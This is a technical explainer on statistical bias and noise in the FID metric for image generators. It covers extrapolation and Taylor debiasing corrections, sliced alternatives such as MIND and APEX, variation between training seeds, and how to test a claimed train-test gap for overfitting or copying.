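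Chong and Forsyth also reduce the noise in the FID by changing the generator's inputs. These are normally independent random numbers, which leave gaps and clusters by chance. Chong and Forsyth instead use a Sobol sequence, a list of points constructed to fill the space evenly. Over 50 evaluations with 50,000 images each, this lowered the standard deviation of the FID from 0.056 to 0.042 for BigGAN and from 0.041 to 0.035 for StyleGAN. The method cannot reduce the noise in a split baseline, because nobody controls the random process that produced the photographs.

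### Higher-order extrapolation

The bias also contains smaller terms in 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, which a straight line ignores. Chen and colleagues remove more of them with a method called VALE, short for variance-aware linear extrapolation. A version of order k fits a polynomial of degree k in 1/n and needs at least k + 1 sample sizes. With parts of N/6, N/3 and N/2 images, for instance, the second-order estimate is

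0.5 × FID(N/6) − 4 × FID(N/3) + 4.5 × FID(N/2)

These weights add up to 1 and cancel both the 1/n and 1/n² terms. The large weights of opposite sign also amplify random error, so a higher order is not always better.

VALE limits this noise by fitting scores from more sample sizes than necessary and giving the larger samples more weight, because their scores vary less. On ImageNet generators, this weighting reduced the typical error by 17% to 26% compared with an ordinary fit, and a better choice of sample sizes reduced it by a further 6% to 12%.

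### Relative Taylor Debiasing

Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), also by Chen and colleagues, prevents most of the bias instead of removing it by extrapolation. The plug-in estimate is too high because the formula squares random errors. Suppose we want the square of a feature's true mean μ. If we average the feature over n images and square the result, we get μ² + L/n on average, where L is the feature's variance. The extra L/n comes from squaring the error in the average. If we instead split the images into two halves and multiply their averages, the two errors are independent, so the product equals μ² on average.

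RTD applies this trick to the covariance term:

1. It uses 60% of the images to compute a rough covariance, called the pilot.
2. It writes the true distance as the pilot's distance plus a series of corrections, in increasing powers of the pilot's relative error.
3. For the correction of degree k, it splits the remaining images into k groups and takes each of the k factors from a different group, so no error multiplies itself.
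4. It stops after a few terms, at degree seven for 50,000 images and Inception-v3 features.

How much the corrected estimators help depends on the number of features, d. The number of images needed to reach a fixed accuracy on Gaussian data grows as d² for the plug-in estimate, d^1.5 for FID∞, d^1.33 for second-order VALE and d for RTD. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on RTD's rate.

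### Accuracy on ImageNet generators

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on the seven generators described earlier. The reference values, based on 300,000 images each, came from RTD itself. The table shows the average error across generators.

| Estimator | Inception-v3, 10,000 images | Inception-v3, 20,000 images | Inception-v3, 50,000 images | DINOv2, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
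| Plug-in | 3.588 | 1.724 | 0.629 | 6.94 |
| FID∞ | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 1.58 |
| VALE, order 1 | 0.223 | 0.153 | 0.123 | 1.55 |
| VALE, order 2 | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 1.26 |
| VALE, order 3 | 1.014 | 0.172 | 0.115 | 1.47 |
| RTD | 101.592 | 0.490 | 0.079 | 1.36 |

With 50,000 images, every correction is much more accurate than the plug-in estimate. Second-order VALE with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend RTD for the standard sample of 50,000 images and second-order VALE when generating images takes a lot of computation. All the calculations take two seconds or less, so computing time is no reason to prefer the plug-in estimate.

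RTD also had the smallest Inception-v3 error against a reference computed with FID∞, so its own reference value does not seem to have favoured it. Some of the remaining error may come not from the estimators but from slight differences between the separate test images and the reference images, for example in how evenly they covered the 1,000 categories. The corrected scores were nearly always below the reference, but when Chen and colleagues drew random samples of 50,000 from the same images that supplied the reference, the typical error of FID∞ was only 0.037.

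VALE's settings were also chosen on images from these same seven generators, so anyone using it on medical scans or small datasets should recheck its accuracy.

### How the corrections fail

With 10,000 images, RTD's average error was 102, far worse than using no correction. The likely reason is that its series stops converging. The series requires the pilot's relative error to stay below 1 in every direction of the feature space. For Gaussian features and p pilot images, the largest relative error is about

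1/(1 − √(d/p))² − 1

With 2,048 features and 6,000 pilot images, this is 4.8, so the terms tend to grow instead of shrinking. It falls below 1 only at about 24,000 pilot images, or 40,000 in total. In practice, RTD was already usable at 30,000, with an error of 0.149, but the only sign that the sample is too small is an absurd score.

FID∞ failed in the simulation with 5,000 Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. The plug-in estimate was 37.86, and FID∞, which extrapolates along a straight line, gave −9.13. Second-order extrapolation gave 6.92, third-order 4.75 and RTD 4.90. The standard deviation of FID∞ across repeated runs was only 0.03, so repeating it would have given nearly the same negative value, which is impossible for a distance.

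The failure came from the smallest sample in the fit, which had 5,000 points for 5,000 features. At that size, Chen and colleagues' limiting formula puts the plug-in estimate about 790 too high, and about 137 of this excess does not scale as 1/n. Fitting that point makes the line too steep and its intercept at 1/n = 0 far too low. Applying the formula to all 15 sample sizes predicts an error of −14.1, exactly as observed. The two-point version, with a smallest sample of 33,333, should have given about 4.0.

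So the smallest sample size in the fit should be several times the number of features. An easy check is to drop the smallest samples and refit. If the corrected score changes by more than its random variation, the higher-order terms still matter.

When the true distance is close to zero, a nearly unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero, as KID does, so a slightly negative result is not necessarily a failure. Rounding such results up to zero would bring some of the bias back.

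### Why correcting only the generated images is not enough

All three methods correct only for the limited number of generated images. Chong and Forsyth keep the real images fixed, and Chen and colleagues treat the real mean and covariance as exactly known. As the generated sample grows, the score therefore approaches the generator's distance to one training set, including that set's sampling errors, rather than to the distribution that set was drawn from.

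For a perfect generator, the remaining distance to the training set is c/N, where N is now the number of training images. This distance is negligible on ImageNet (0.025) but not on CIFAR-10 (0.53). The table gives the expected corrected scores on CIFAR-10 with c = 26,250, for a perfect generator and for a copier that draws training images at random.

| | Corrected FID to training set | Corrected FID to test set | Train-test gap |
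|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Perfect generator | 0.53 | 2.63 | 2.10 |

The copier still has the better score on the training set. The correction doesn't change the gaps, because the bias from the generated images already cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

The two-point formula cancels the bias from both the generated and the real images if we compute FID on a third of each set and then on two thirds of each. Against the test set, the expected result is 0 for the perfect generator and 0.53 for the copier, which are their true distances from the source.

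Against the training set, the same procedure gives the copier −0.53. The result is negative because the procedure subtracts the bias expected from independent errors, but the copies share the training set's errors. Correcting for bias on both sides therefore requires held-out images. Chen and colleagues mention the problem with two unknown distributions but leave it open, so this extension relies on the 1/n rule alone. Its noise on a test set of 10,000 images has not yet been measured.

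### MIND and APEX

Berthet and colleagues propose replacing the Fréchet distance instead of correcting it. Their Monge Inception Distance (MIND) compares Inception-v3 features along one random direction at a time. Projecting each image's features onto a direction gives one number per image. MIND sorts the numbers from each set, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If three real images give 1, 4 and 2 and three generated ones give 3, 2 and 6, the sorted pairs are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 6), and the result is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. MIND averages this result over 100 to 1,000 directions, then multiplies it by about 6,000 (three times the number of features) to bring the scores close to familiar FID values.

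Berthet and colleagues claim that MIND with 5,000 images can replace FID with 50,000, and that it is over 100 times faster to compute. They tested it on 64-pixel ImageNet images in several ways:

- They measured how often two samples of real photographs scored further apart than a real and a generated sample. MIND separated the two cases with 5,000 images per sample, while FID needed more than 10,000.
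- They ranked five saved versions of one diffusion model over 512 trials. MIND did about as well as a kernel distance and a version of FID computed along single directions.
- They ranked real photographs by the strength of added blur, by the opacity of added squares and by the share of celebrity faces mixed in. With at least 5,000 images, MIND matched the kernel distance, and FID did worse on all three tasks.

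These tests are useful because they measure wrong decisions rather than closeness to zero. The single-direction FID result suggests that much of the advantage comes from the projections, which avoid estimating two million covariances separately. The tenfold saving is relative to the uncorrected FID, and second-order VALE already works with 10,000 images.

MIND is more stable than FID partly because it is less sensitive to some differences. Suppose two Gaussian sources have the same mean, but one varies only in half of the 2,048 feature dimensions and the other only in the remaining half, with variance v in each dimension. Their FID is 2,048v, the largest possible for these variances. Yet both have a variance of about v/2 along almost any random direction, so their MIND is only about 3v. A shift in the mean with an FID of 1 has a MIND of 3. Relative to FID, MIND therefore gives this extreme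 covariance difference about 2,000 times less weight than the shift. KID has a similar weakness.

In theory, MIND is zero only when two feature distributions are identical, whereas FID is zero whenever their means and covariances match. But like the plug-in FID estimate, the MIND estimate cannot be negative, so MIND needs its own baseline computed between real data splits.

APEX, by Gallegati and colleagues, uses the same sorting method on newer features. One version uses 768 features from CLIP. The other joins features from three depths of DINOv2, 3,072 in total, to combine fine texture with the overall content of the image. Gallegati and colleagues describe APEX as sample-efficient, partly on the basis of a theorem about how many random directions are sufficient. That number grows with the underlying complexity of the data and the number of images, but not with the number of features.

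This theorem bounds the error from using random directions instead of all possible directions on the same images, but not the error from having too few images. The formula also contains quantities that are unknown in practice, so Gallegati and colleagues choose the number of directions by experiment.

The APEX paper tests its measure on everyday photographs, faces, skin lesions, chest X-rays, satellite pictures and AI-generated images. It damages the images with noise, blur, compression and colour shifts, varies the sample size, and compares the scores with human judgements. It reports that APEX responds reliably to damage and stays stable within and across datasets. The range of image types is a strength, since most tests of FID use ImageNet or faces. But a measure that detects visible damage may still miss the small difference between a good generator's images and fresh photographs.

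### Variation between training runs

An unbiased score would still describe only one trained network. Training depends on random choices, so training the same model again gives a network with a different true distance. Researchers can repeat a run by reusing its seed, the number that determines these choices.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured how much FID varies with the random seed. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a mid-sized diffusion-type model, on 256-pixel ImageNet images, then scored each copy ten times with 50,000 fresh images. The 250 FIDs averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

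The standard deviation of the FID was 0.137 between samples from one network and 0.438 between the average scores of different networks, so the FID varied 3.2 times as much with retraining as with resampling. With only 25 networks, the 0.438 is uncertain by about 14%, which is too little to change the conclusion. With DINOv2 features, the ratio was 4.8.

To find the cause, Dufour and colleagues varied one random choice at a time and fixed the rest:

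| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|
| All random choices | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images during training | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences between processors | 0.047 |

Fixing the starting weights would not remove the problem, because no single choice is responsible. Starting weights that worked well with one order of images and noise often did badly with another. Rounding differences changed the final weights by about 5% but had almost no effect on the FID.

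The variation also persisted with larger models and longer training. Across four model sizes and training runs of up to two million steps, the standard deviation between networks stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest model, the best run reached the same score after one million steps as the worst run did after two million. A 1.3 times training speedup reported from one run per method could therefore be due to chance. Tuning guidance strength separately for each network and sample reduced the variation to 0.67%, but it also changed which networks ranked best.

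Dufour and colleagues give several thresholds for an inconclusive difference, from 1.3% to 4%. The right one depends on the comparison. For two methods with one training run each, both scores vary, so the 95% threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 1.3%, or 3.6%. At an FID of 15, that is 0.54. With r runs per method, the threshold shrinks by a factor of √r, so establishing a difference of 0.1 at that FID would take about 30 runs of each method.

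These percentages come from one family of models with average FIDs of 7 or more. The best ImageNet models now score between 1 and 2, and half of that may be sampling bias that hardly changes between runs, so the 1.3% figure may not apply to them. The experiment also used only training images as the reference, so it does not show how much the train-test gap varies. The gap may vary less than FID itself, because a poor run usually raises FID against both sets.

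### Testing a claimed train-test gap

Suppose a CIFAR-10 generator has an FID of 3.1 to the 50,000 training images and 5.6 to the 10,000 test images, and someone claims that the gap of 2.5 shows overfitting. These numbers are invented, but the procedure applies to any dataset.

The first step is to make the reference sets equal in size by averaging the FIDs to five separate sets of 10,000 training images, as before. All images must go through the same processing code. With c = 26,250, the smaller reference adds 2.1 points, so the average training score should be about 5.2, and the gap falls from 2.5 to 0.4.

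The next step is to find out how large a gap can arise by chance. This involves pooling the stored features of all 60,000 real images, choosing 10,000 at random as a substitute test set, and dividing the rest into five groups. The gap is then recomputed with the same generated images, and the process is repeated until there are 99 shuffled gaps. If the generator is no closer to its training images than to other images from the same source, the original gap of 0.4 should look like one of these shuffled gaps, with a 1 in 100 chance of being larger than all 99.

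The earlier re-splitting test can use the same shuffles to show whether the original training and test sets differ. If they do, that difference could have caused the gap without any overfitting.

The next step is to train the model several times with different seeds. If every run uses the original split, the same chance differences between that training set and test set affect all the gaps, and averaging cannot remove them. Drawing a new random split for each run is better. It requires no extra training and also removes any systematic difference between the original sets. Five runs with gaps between 0.3 and 0.5 would be much stronger evidence than one run with a gap of 0.4.

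It is also useful to compute an unbiased measure such as KID, whose expected gap is zero for a perfect generator even when the reference sets differ in size. If the generated images also have a lower KID to the training set than to the test set, the average features probably differ. If they do not, the FID gap may still be real, since KID is much less sensitive to covariances. FID against the test set, corrected on both sides, is also useful because it estimates how far the generator is from the source.

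Copying needs a separate test, which finds the most similar real image in the pool of 60,000 for each generated image. If the generator has no special relation to its training set, this match should be a training image five times out of six (83.3%). If a tenth of the output were copies, the share would rise to 85%. The shuffles show how much this share varies by chance. A few hundred copies among 50,000 images would barely change it, so the closest matches also need direct inspection. Feature Likelihood Divergence can serve as a further check on heavy copying.

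These tests can disagree. Complete copying would add 2c/N, or 1.05, to the gap, so we would expect a gap of 0.4 if 38% of the output were copied. If the gap is 0.4 but the search finds copies in only 1% of the output, the generator has probably matched its training set's statistics without reproducing its images. If the search finds exact copies, the model has copied those images even if the gap is close to zero.
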